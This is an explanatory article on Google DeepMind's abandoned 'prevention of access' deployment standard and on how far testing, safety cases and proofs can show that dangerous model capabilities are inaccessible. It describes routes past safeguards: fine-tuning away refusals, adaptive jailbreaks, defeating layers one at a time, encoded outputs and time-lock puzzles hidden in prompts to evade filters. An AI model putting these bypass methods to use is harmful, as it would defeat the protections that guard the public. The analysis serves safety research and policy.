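# Preventing access to dangerous AI capabilities with high confidence

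## What "prevention of access" means and where the standard comes from

Prevention of access is a standard for deploying artificial intelligence (AI) models that could help someone cause severe harm. A developer meets it when it has high confidence that nobody can get the dangerous capability out of the model. The term comes from the *Frontier Safety Framework*, a policy that Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, first published in May 2024. It was the strictest of the framework's four levels of protection, and the policy described the technical options for reaching it as an open research problem. Google DeepMind dropped the level from the next version, less than nine months later.

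Frontier AI safety policies set out in advance which abilities of a future model would be dangerous and what the developer would do on finding them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Such policies are based on thresholds, the points at which a particular ability would pose a severe risk and require new protections. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In 2024, one was the ability to give a non-expert significant help in developing a known biological threat, and another was the ability to fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on weakly defended organisations.

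### Terms and access routes

A capability is a kind of task that a model can do. A model's capabilities depend on its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples. Developers fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests, but an outsider with the weights can fine-tune the model again to remove those refusals.

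A safeguard is any measure that stops people from using a capability. Examples include trained refusals, checks on who holds an account, monitoring of what users do, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. To find weak points before an attacker does, a developer asks a group of people, called the red team, to try to get past the safeguards. The developer may then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough in a stated setting.

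Someone who wants a capability that the developer has tried to close off has several routes to it:

- Prompting: a user rewords a refused question until the model answers.
- Fine-tuning: a customer of a service that offers training on the customer's own examples trains the refusals away.
- Stolen weights: hackers copy the weights from the developer's servers and run the model without its filters.
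- Borrowed credentials: someone logs in through the account of an approved research laboratory.
- Insiders: an employee who can use a version without safeguards puts it to a private purpose.
- Copying from outputs: a competitor collects a great many of the model's answers and trains a second model on them until it can do the same task.

A safeguard that blocks one route to a dangerous capability may not block another. A classifier that caught every harmful prompt would not stop someone who stole the weights, because the classifier is a separate program and the thief could run the model without it. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains that weights are guarded so closely because access to them allows the removal of most safeguards.

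The 2024 framework covers most of these routes in some form, including compromised accounts of staff with access to the raw model. It does not explicitly mention copying from outputs. Its deployment protections apply to "models and their descendants", which could perhaps include models copied this way, but Google DeepMind did not define "descendants".

### The four deployment levels of 2024

Google DeepMind divided its protections into two tables. Security mitigations keep the weights from leaving the company. Once a model is in use, deployment mitigations manage who can access a critical capability and limit how much the model displays it. The deployment table has four levels.

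| Level | Name | What the level asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Status quo | Fine-tuning for safety, and filters against general misuse |
| 1 | Mitigations targeting the critical capability | The full set of prevailing industry safeguards, aimed at the specific capability where appropriate, with periodic red-teaming |
| 2 | Safety case with red team validation | Safeguards that keep the number of incidents below an amount fixed in advance; release only after tests show that they meet the target; some protection against inappropriate internal access |
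| 3 | Prevention of access | High confidence that nobody can access the capability at all; highly restricted and monitored internal use; high security |

At level 2, the developer first writes a safety case that considers what the capability is and where the model will run, and uses it to set a target for how robust the safeguards must be. It then builds much the same safeguards as at level 1, and a red team attacks them. The developer releases the model only if the safeguards meet the target. If the target allowed two incidents a year, a product with one successful misuse in its first year would meet it, and the developer could call the safeguards a success.

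The same product would fail level 3, where the budget is zero. Level 3 also requires the developer to count instances of access rather than the incidents counted at level 2. Google DeepMind did not define "incidents", but the word suggests some actual misuse. A hobbyist who jailbreaks a model out of curiosity, reads its instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous and does nothing with them has accessed the capability but arguably caused no incident.

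Level 3 requires "high levels of confidence that capabilities cannot be accessed at all", not certainty. The company did not specify a numerical confidence level, and determining how much testing could support such a claim is a separate statistical problem. Because the standard is no access at all, a developer who knows of a working jailbreak cannot meet it by arguing that few people will find the jailbreak.

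### Reading the level 3 entry

The first of the entry's three sentences states the standard, and the second describes the technical options as "currently an open research problem". The third is a fragment, "Highly restricted and monitored internal use, alongside high security", and it is unclear whether developers must do this in addition to preventing access or may do it instead while the research problem stays open. If it is an additional requirement, the standard is as hard to meet as it looks. If it is an alternative, a company could satisfy level 3 by limiting the model to internal use under those conditions.

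The level 2 entry is the best guide to the third sentence of level 3. It also ends with a line about the company's own staff, which calls for "some protection against inappropriate internal access", gives automated monitoring and logging of large internal deployments as an example, and adds a security level. In both entries, the main text sets a target for the safeguards, and the last line covers insiders and the protection of the weights. On this reading, the level 3 sentence is the stricter version of the last line of level 2, and it adds to the prevention requirement rather than replacing it.

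A clarification from Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of the framework's developers, fits that reading. In May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety plans, complained in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* that the document did not separate internal from external deployment. According to an edit to that post, Shah answered that "deployment" means external deployment by default and that the document treats "internal access" separately. The first sentence of level 3 would therefore concern what outsiders can reach, and the third what employees may do.

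The grammar still leaves room for doubt. The fragment comes straight after the admission that nobody yet knows how to meet the standard, where one would expect an interim measure. And if "deployment" means external deployment, outsiders cannot reach an internal-only model through any product, whatever its safeguards. On either reading, "at all" cannot mean that no human gets access, because the entry allows some employees to keep using the model. It more naturally means that nobody without permission gets the capability, by any route.

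### Foreseeable fine-tuning, security levels and missing assignments

A footnote makes the standard harder to meet than the table alone suggests. Google DeepMind wrote that a model's capabilities included those that would result from "any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding". Scaffolding is the software around a model that turns it into a working system, for instance by letting it run code, search the web and carry out long tasks. By this definition, a model that refuses every request about toxins but answers them after a little further training has the capability. To show that nobody could access it, a developer would have to show either that fine-tuning could not bring it out or that nobody was in a position to fine-tune the model.

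Which fine-tuning is foreseeable depends on who has the weights, because a thief who has them can train the model however he likes, while a customer who can only type prompts cannot train it at all. Security therefore matters, and a separate table grades it from 0 to 4, following a scale from RAND, an American research institute. At level 0 a company has ordinary corporate controls such as multi-factor authentication. At level 2 staff outside the core research team cannot access the raw weights on their own authority, apart from exceptions for business need. At level 4 generally no human can access the weights, and specialised hardware makes it difficult even for well-funded attackers to get in. The entry for deployment level 2 pairs it with security level 2, but the entry for prevention of access gives only the words "high security", with no number.

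Version 1.0 also did not assign any capability to a level. Google DeepMind listed this under future work, as plans that would "map the CCLs to the security and deployment levels described" (CCLs are critical capability levels). The strictest standard therefore existed for nearly nine months without any stated capability that required it. One guess is that it would have applied to a model that could fully automate AI research, because the document's most serious rationale was that such a model could give anyone with enough computing power a short path to still more powerful systems.

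Stein-Perlman noted that the mitigations were not connected to evaluation results or other triggers, and that the word "commit" never appears in the framework. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that it had mitigation levels but no mitigation plans. The objection is fair, though the omission mattered most for level 3. Google DeepMind also wrote that if a model reached a threshold before the protections were ready, it would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps to ensure that no model with a critical capability was released without appropriate deployment mitigations. Given the company's admission about open research, this rule would have kept any capability assigned to level 3 undeployed until somebody solved the problem, but the company assigned none to that level.

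### What became of the level

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) replaces the deployment levels with a single process for every model that reaches a critical capability level for misuse. The company develops safeguards together with a safety case, an internal governance body judges whether the case is adequate before general release, and staff revise the case afterwards as red-teaming and new threat analysis come in. The phrase "prevention of access" appears only in one footnote, where the company explains that the process derives from the old level 2, "extends naturally" to risks that require prevention of access, and is worth applying to all critical capabilities. Google DeepMind presented the change as more rigorous.

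For most capabilities it probably was, since something like level 2 became the minimum. At the top of the scale the effect was different. A safety case can be made for any target, including zero access, so the footnote is right that the process could extend that far. But version 2.0 doesn't specify which risks require zero access, or require any safety case to aim for it. Its test is that severe risks have been "minimised to an appropriate level". The footnote also helps interpret the 2024 entry. If a process of safeguards and safety cases extends naturally to prevention of access, the company presumably meant something that safeguards would achieve, and not simply a decision to keep a model internal.

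The same version did assign security levels to capabilities, as the company had promised. It recommended RAND's level 2 for the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber thresholds, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. It dropped the old footnote on foreseeable fine-tuning. Evaluators would instead "seek to equip the model with appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations" in testing, which keeps part of the idea in test practice but not in the definition of capability.

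Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) drops even the footnote about prevention of access. Deployment mitigations count as adequate if the evidence suggests that they have reduced the increase in the likelihood of severe harm to an acceptable level. The company may consider how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted such misuse before, and whether a competitor's public model is equally capable and less well protected, in which case one more release adds little risk. None of these considerations would help a developer show that a capability is inaccessible. The suggested safeguards include detecting and patching jailbreaks, which is sensible, but a developer can patch a jailbreak only after someone has found it.

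Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases the whole decision on whether the residual risk, the risk left once all planned protections are in place, is acceptable. The current version is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, according to the list of versions in Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*. It adds a lower tier of tracked capability levels for harm that would be significant but not severe, and it raises the recommended security for misuse thresholds to "Security Level 2+", with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. For misuse, the company requires deployment mitigations only when it releases a model externally. It judges that baseline controls such as background checks and access restrictions deal adequately with misuse by its own staff. For models that could speed up AI research, it also reviews high-risk internal deployments.

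*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an analysis by a member of the research organisation GovAI, rates the update as an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. This reliance matters more for a test of acceptable risk than it would have for level 3, because the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, whereas an outsider can refute a claim of no access with a single jailbreak.

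The 2024 wording is therefore no longer Google DeepMind's policy, and AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, marks the old version as defunct in its entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The company's recent conduct does not amount to prevention of access either. In autumn 2026 Google announced its model Gemini 4 Argon, and Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Gemini 4 Argon* that, according to the summary of its frontier safety assessment, Google could not rule out various thresholds. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google at first released the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts and planned to widen access after their feedback. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on robustness to jailbreaks and on trusted access, the practice of giving stronger capabilities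 only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. A staged release like this reduces the number of people who might misuse a model, but it involves no claim that everyone else is kept out.

The research problem remained after the level that named it was dropped. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, still described the state of such protections as "nascent" a year after the first framework.

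### Meeting the standard without losing the model

A developer can easily prevent access by not training a model that would have the capability, or by deleting the model afterwards. For the most extreme threshold of 2024, the full automation of AI research, Mowshowitz would want a laboratory to delete the weights unless it had built the system on purpose and understood it far better than anyone currently does. Deletion works only if it reaches every copy, including stolen ones. With that exception, both methods fully meet the standard, but they also give up everything else the model could do.

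The loss can be large because dangerous and useful abilities are closely related. A model that finds software flaws can help an engineer repair them or an intruder exploit them, a property known as dual use. In 2024 Google DeepMind acknowledged that critical capabilities may be closely associated with beneficial ones and that misuse can be hard to tell from beneficial use. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), the accompanying announcement, says that stronger protections may slow innovation and make capabilities less broadly accessible.

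Anyone trying to meet the standard has to specify which capabilities to preserve and for whom. They could remove the dangerous capability from the model for everyone and keep the rest for the public, or they could keep the dangerous capability for a small number of approved people and block everyone else. The second approach satisfies "cannot be accessed at all" only if "accessed" means accessed without permission, and people could still reach the capability through borrowed credentials, insiders or stolen weights. Those routes would matter much less under the first approach, provided that the capability is really absent and no foreseeable fine-tuning would bring it back.

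## How much testing would justify high confidence

A red-team test in which every attack fails does not prove that access is impossible. How strongly it supports that claim depends on how likely the test was to expose a bypass if one existed, and that likelihood can be small when bypasses are rare or attackers are inventive.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers make n independent attempts to get past a safeguard, each with the same unknown probability p of success, and every attempt fails. The probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability is only 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

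*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) tested several leading models with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks each. On two of them it found no universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works on most harmful requests in a whole domain. For those two models, the rule of three gives a 95% confidence upper bound of 0.3% on the share of attacks that are universal jailbreaks. If the true rate were 0.3%, an attacker who tried another 1,000 such attacks would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The attack toolkit could generate more than 100 million combinations, so if the sample was representative, finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 attempts is compatible with about 300,000 existing.

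An upper bound is deliberately pessimistic, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. Laplace's rule of succession gives a middle estimate by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test. After 1,000 failed attempts, the next attempt has a 1 in 1,002 chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts is about 50%.

Someone who was initially 50% sure that the safeguard was perfect, and otherwise thought every failure rate equally likely, would be 99.9% sure after the same test. But that result depends on assuming that an imperfect safeguard would almost certainly fail more than once in a thousand attacks. A developer who has already fixed the common failures should expect the remaining ones to be rare. A safeguard that fails once in a million attacks would pass a 1,000-attack test 99.9% of the time, so passing does little to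 distinguish it from a perfect one.

Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. At a minute each, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one red-teamer, so only automated testing can approach that number. Even at that rate, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a model that receives a million queries a day would produce about one harmful answer a day.

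### Estimating rare failures with fewer trials

Rare failures are to be expected, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may refuse a request thousands of times before answering it. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five openly available models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers per request. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

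These models were fairly small and lacked the classifiers that companies add to their products. An automated judge graded the answers, and with 10,000 answers per request, even a rare grading error could make a safe request look unsafe. The exact percentages may therefore be too high, but a test that asks each question only once would clearly miss a lot.

The same researchers use importance sampling to measure such failures with fewer samples. They adjust the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, sample answers from this unsafe version, and correct for the adjustment. If the unsafe version produces a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near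 one in 10,000. However, each estimate applies to only one wording of a request, and innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) deals with this variation between wordings. For each test query, the researchers estimate the probability p that it elicits the harmful behaviour, and convert p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests that the highest score among n queries should rise linearly with log n. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in their test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

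This method can help a company planning a launch anticipate failures that a small trial would miss. But it assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers, and the misuse experiments simulated attackers who do not adapt. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied probabilities too small for random sampling to detect. They used small models and inputs whose distribution they had specified exactly, and even then they concluded that stronger guarantees about worst-case behaviour would need new methods.

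### Attackers who adapt

The arithmetic so far assumes that each attack is drawn at random from a fixed pool, but a real attacker chooses the next attempt based on the result of the last one. For example, a four-digit combination lock has 10,000 possible combinations, so a tester who tries 1,000 at random has a 90% chance of never opening it. But if the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, a thief who listens for the clicks needs at most 40 tries. The tester's result is a fair measure of how well the lock resists random guessing, but it is almost no evidence of how well the lock would resist the thief.

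A model can give similar clues, for instance when it answers part of a request or refuses one wording less firmly than another. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested published defences with adaptive attacks, which learn from such responses. Against the Circuit Breakers defence, the attack succeeded on every request in a standard benchmark. The paper concludes that fixed tests alone are not enough to show that a defence is robust. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one set of experiments in which adaptive attacks bypassed 12 defences and another in which they bypassed all eight defences tested. Some of these defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. A commercial system with several layers may hold up better than a single published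 defence, but only adaptive testing can show whether it does.

The testers' own attempts may also be less independent than the rule of three assumes. If 1,000 attacks consist of ten small variations on each of 100 ideas, the effective sample is closer to 100 and the upper bound closer to 3%.

Test results also go out of date, because many more people look for jailbreaks after release, and anyone who finds a universal one can publish it for others to copy. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends that developers reassess their safeguards regularly, since new jailbreaks can weaken protections that were sufficient at launch.

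### Evaluations as lower bounds

When a model completes a task, evaluators know it can do at least that much, but when it fails, they know only that their methods did not bring the ability out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues on this basis that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds. In one of its examples, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws in a test of one common kind. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

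For safeguards, too, a red team's best result is a lower bound on what attackers can achieve, because an attacker might know a method that the team did not try. Barnett and Thiergart accept that misuse testing could work in principle if the evaluators are better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. Attackers would then probably fail wherever the evaluators had failed.

Evaluators can have advantages over outsiders, such as permission to fine-tune the model or access to a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, but matching a state is much harder, partly because little is publicly known about what states can do. The evaluators' advantages also disappear if someone steals the weights. Evidence from even an excellent red team therefore depends on security measures that the team did not test.

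### Adding up layers and routes

Developers usually respond to imperfect safeguards by stacking several, which engineers call defence in depth. Suppose trained refusals, a classifier that checks requests and another that checks answers each miss 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If all three miss the same attacks, for example because none can detect a particular disguise, the stack misses one in a hundred.

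Even a rare flaw can cause more failures than independent flaws do if every layer shares it. If one attack in 10,000 exploits such a flaw, at least one attack in 10,000 will get through the whole stack, 100 times the rate for independent layers. Shared flaws are plausible when one company builds all the layers, perhaps from related models and similar training data.

The assumption of independence also makes a stack look much easier to verify than it is. By the rule of three, if a layer misses nothing in 300 trials, its miss rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence. A developer with three layers could therefore run 900 trials, multiply the three bounds and claim a failure rate of at most one in a million. Establishing that bound by testing the complete stack would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

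An attacker who can tell which layer stopped an attempt may be able to defeat the layers one at a time. If each of three layers lets through one attempt in a hundred, getting past all three at once takes about a million attempts on average. Getting past them one at a time takes about 300, provided that the solution to one layer still works when combined with the next. Developers can make this harder by hiding which layer blocked a request.

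An attacker must get past every layer but needs only one open access route, so confidence combines differently across routes than across layers. If a developer is 95% confident that each of the six routes, from prompting to copying from outputs, is closed, and these judgements are independent, it should be only about 74% confident that all six are closed. Depending on how the risks are related, the figure could be anywhere from 70% to 95%.

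A developer's confidence that it has prevented access can never exceed its confidence that the weakest route is blocked. A developer that is 99.9% sure users can't gain access through prompting, but only 60% sure that nobody can steal the weights, can be at most 60% confident that it has prevented access, and further work on prompts will not raise that limit. The AI Security Institute's principles cover safeguards on what users can do and on who gets an account, but not security against model theft, so a developer could follow them perfectly and still have no evidence about whether its weights can be stolen.

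### How a safety case turns effort into risk

A misuse safety case estimates how much effort a bypass takes and how many would-be attackers would make that effort, so it does not need to prove that no bypass exists. The AI Security Institute divides the work into five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute recommends that third parties either gather some of the evidence or assess it.

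*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) makes such an argument for a hypothetical developer. The developer has to show that its AI assistant does not increase expected harm by more than a threshold T, which might be a number of deaths per year. The assumed attackers are novices with less than $30,000, who must spend at least two weeks on an attempt to have any chance of causing large-scale harm.

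Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers, paid according to their success, try to get the protected model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each person has gotten answered after a given amount of time. Constant account bans would disrupt the test, so the red-teamers keep their accounts and the developer adds the time they would have lost to each ban. A separate team measures this time by trying to get around the identity checks. The developer uses these measurements to estimate E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests.

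A second calculation, which Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model, converts this time into risk. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year, a, and the expected damage from a successful one, D. They also estimate how long novices persist, as a distribution f(t), and the probability p(t) that an attempt of length t succeeds. The annual risk is then

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Safeguards reduce R by delaying the attacker. If a novice with an unprotected model makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards they take r/Q + E(r) days, so the novice reaches the same chance of success E(r) days later. The developer calculates R for the protected model and subtracts the risk that would exist without any model. The difference must stay below T.

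As a hypothetical example, suppose that ten novices a year make an attempt, and that anyone who gets 100 answers has a one in ten chance of success. Without safeguards, getting the answers takes 20 days and half the novices persist that long, so the expected number of successes is 0.5 a year. If safeguards add 180 days and only one novice in 50 persists for the full 200, the expected number falls by a factor of 25, to 0.02 a year. A sufficiently patient novice can still get every answer.

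Testing continues after release, and the hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, if necessary by restricting access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak to see whether a month was short enough. With their example parameters, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to cause harm with the model's answers.

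This kind of argument suits level 2 of Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, where safeguards only had to meet a target. It cannot support level 3, even with T set to zero, because E(r) measures how long success takes and level 3 would require it to be infinite for every attacker. A red team that fails for 1,000 hours has shown only that it needs more than 1,000 hours. Allowing a month for repairs also means accepting that outsiders may have the capability in the meantime. The example deals only with novices, and its evidence that the safeguards will stay in place is a judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both willing and able to remove them.

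### Bounded risk as the target

Many people who work on safeguards would reply that bounded risk is the sensible target anyway. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example safety case as a way to justify the claim that misuse risks remain "below pre-specified levels". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise aims for safety cases that show misuse risk is "tolerably low".

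The reply is strong. Harm is what matters, and most people who get past a safeguard will not cause any. A zero-access standard also does not count partial progress. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, some models' safeguards are improving because companies have invested in them, but all remain vulnerable. All these models would fail level 3, including those that had become much harder to misuse. A risk calculation can also include protections outside the model that do not prevent access, such as hardening power grids against cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

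The case for bounded risk weakens as the possible harm grows. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave open the problem of threats that develop too quickly for a developer to respond. They also describe the uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. For a capability that causes moderate damage, the calculation can still guide a decision, because the risk may be below the threshold even if the estimate is off by a factor of ten.

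Suppose that one success would kill a million people and that the threshold is one expected death a year. The developer would have to show that the model adds fewer than one success per million years. No red team could measure a rate that low, and expert estimates of how many people will try and how long they will persist are unlikely to be precise enough to establish it. For capabilities this dangerous, a bounded-risk case would need evidence almost as strong as the evidence needed to show that access is prevented.

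## Mathematical limits on filters and trained refusals

A mathematical proof could justify more confidence than red-teaming because it would cover every possible attack. But most published proofs about filters and trained refusals show that some attack must succeed, given certain assumptions about the model, the safeguard and the attacker. The better those assumptions fit real developers and attackers, the more reason the proofs give to doubt that access can be prevented.

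### Behaviour that training makes rare

Refusal training makes harmful answers less likely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied whether making them very unlikely is enough. They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability the model assigns to a stretch of text, P₋ and P₊ are its probabilities under the bad and good sources, and α is the weight of the bad source before any prompt. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the bad source's average score is at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. The two sources must also stay distinguishable, meaning that in text generated by the bad source, the logarithm of each new sentence's probability under the bad source divided by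 its probability under the good source must average more than β.

Theorem 1 states that for any ε above zero, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and that the prompt needs a length of only

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences. The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which source is writing. The model continues whichever source best fits the text so far, and each sentence typical of the bad source multiplies the odds on that source by roughly e^β. If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, five sentences are enough. These values of α and β lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimate for Meta's Llama models. Training that made α a thousand times smaller would lengthen the prompt by only one or two sentences.

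Other defences also lengthen the prompt an attacker needs without making the attack impossible. If the developer puts a fixed instruction before every conversation, the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to the instruction's length. If the system generates n answers and picks the best-behaved one, the prompt needs another (log n)/β sentences.

To test the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, the researchers needed the bad source. They could not extract it from the model, so they fine-tuned a second copy to behave disagreeably and used its text as prompts. The original model took on the behaviour within a few sentences, close to the three sentences given by their fitted formula. β was about five times as large in the safety-trained model as in the version without that training. The researchers conjecture that the training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to trigger.

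Any language model can imitate a disagreeable attitude, but a dangerous capability requires a source that reliably gives correct technical help. The equation must hold with the same α for text of every length. A model that could produce correct instructions only by luck would not satisfy it, because the probability of staying correct would shrink towards zero with each further sentence. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a model that never learned the material. It also covers only the model itself. The prompt in the proof is text that the bad source would write, and a separate filter might recognise it.

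### Judging an answer by its meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines what such filters can achieve. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, implies that no algorithm can block every program that would act as malware while passing every other program.

For example, no checker can correctly determine for every program whether it will ever delete a user's files. If one could, it could also determine whether any program Q that deletes nothing ever finishes. We could write a new program that runs Q and then deletes the files, and check whether the new program ever deletes them, which it does only if Q finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it finishes.

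As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because computers have limited memory and answers have a maximum length. It also concerns a filter that must never pass a forbidden output or block a permitted one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) treats these two errors separately. It proves that if a model can produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. Where no such algorithm exists, every filter that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

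To prevent access, a filter only has to block everything forbidden, and a filter that refused to output any program at all would do that. A filter can therefore prevent access despite undecidability, but only by blocking some legitimate answers. The theorem does not show how many of those answers people would miss. Amer and colleagues point out that it gives no lower bound on the average error rate. In principle, a filter could judge every answer of up to a page correctly by looking it up in an enormous finite list, and make mistakes only on longer ones.

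Glukhov and colleagues prove another theorem, which holds even when answers are limited in length. It assumes that the model can write its answer in any reversible code the user requests, and that the filter has access only to the answer, with no information about which codes the user can read. Under these assumptions, the filter must permit everything or nothing. A harmful text is still harmful in a code its reader understands, and for any forbidden text and any permitted text, some code turns the first into the second. Any text the filter permits could therefore be a forbidden text in encoded form.

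The theorem by Glukhov and colleagues makes a strong assumption, that an attacker can use any reversible code. A code that turned a particular set of dangerous instructions into a soup recipe would have to be built around those instructions, and someone who could write it would have little need for the model. Real attackers have to use general-purpose codes, whose output usually doesn't look like a soup recipe. A filter that also reads the user's request could detect the instruction to encode the answer, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't cover such filters.

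For AI agents, Amer and colleagues suggest checking actions instead of text. A monitor that can see and stop each action before it happens can perfectly enforce a rule, such as "never send a file to an outside address", as long as an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions break it. This would help against automated cyberattacks that run on the developer's systems, but not against written instructions for making a pathogen, because the monitor cannot see what the reader does with them.

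### Filters weaker than the model

Even where an exact filter exists, it may need too much computing time. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters that read each prompt before the model does and run significantly faster than the model. These filters cannot see the model's weights, although their designers may send the model test prompts. The paper's main theorem states that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of adversarial prompts such that the adversarial prompts can make the model produce harmful answers and no such filter can tell them from the innocent ones.

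The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that the sender can lock quickly but that take a chosen amount of computation to open. In the standard version, opening the puzzle means computing

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers. Cryptographers believe that anyone who does not know the primes must square r, keep the remainder after division by n, and repeat this t times, with no way to share the work among many computers. The sender knows the primes and can use them to shorten the exponent, so that even if t is a billion, a few thousand multiplications are enough. In the proof, the attacker sets t so that the model has time to open the puzzle and the filter does not. The attacker then hides the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt.

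The theorem proves only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues construct a model that searches its prompts for hidden puzzles. They admit that this is contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have often led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) applies the same idea to filters that companies have deployed, exploiting the gap in computing power between filter and model.

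The main theorem does not rule out filtering answers, since the model still has to write something harmful that the user can read. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, which holds even for filters with more computing power than the model. For any model, they construct another whose answers are harmful but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates this result in a more general notation. The harm is hidden behind a puzzle that would take any practical filter too long to solve, and its severity is determined by a hypothetical oracle that represents consequences in the world.

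A person looking for weapon instructions could not ordinarily read such an answer either. The theorem fits better with harm that appears only when somebody acts on the answer, as in the paper's example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. According to the paper, an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

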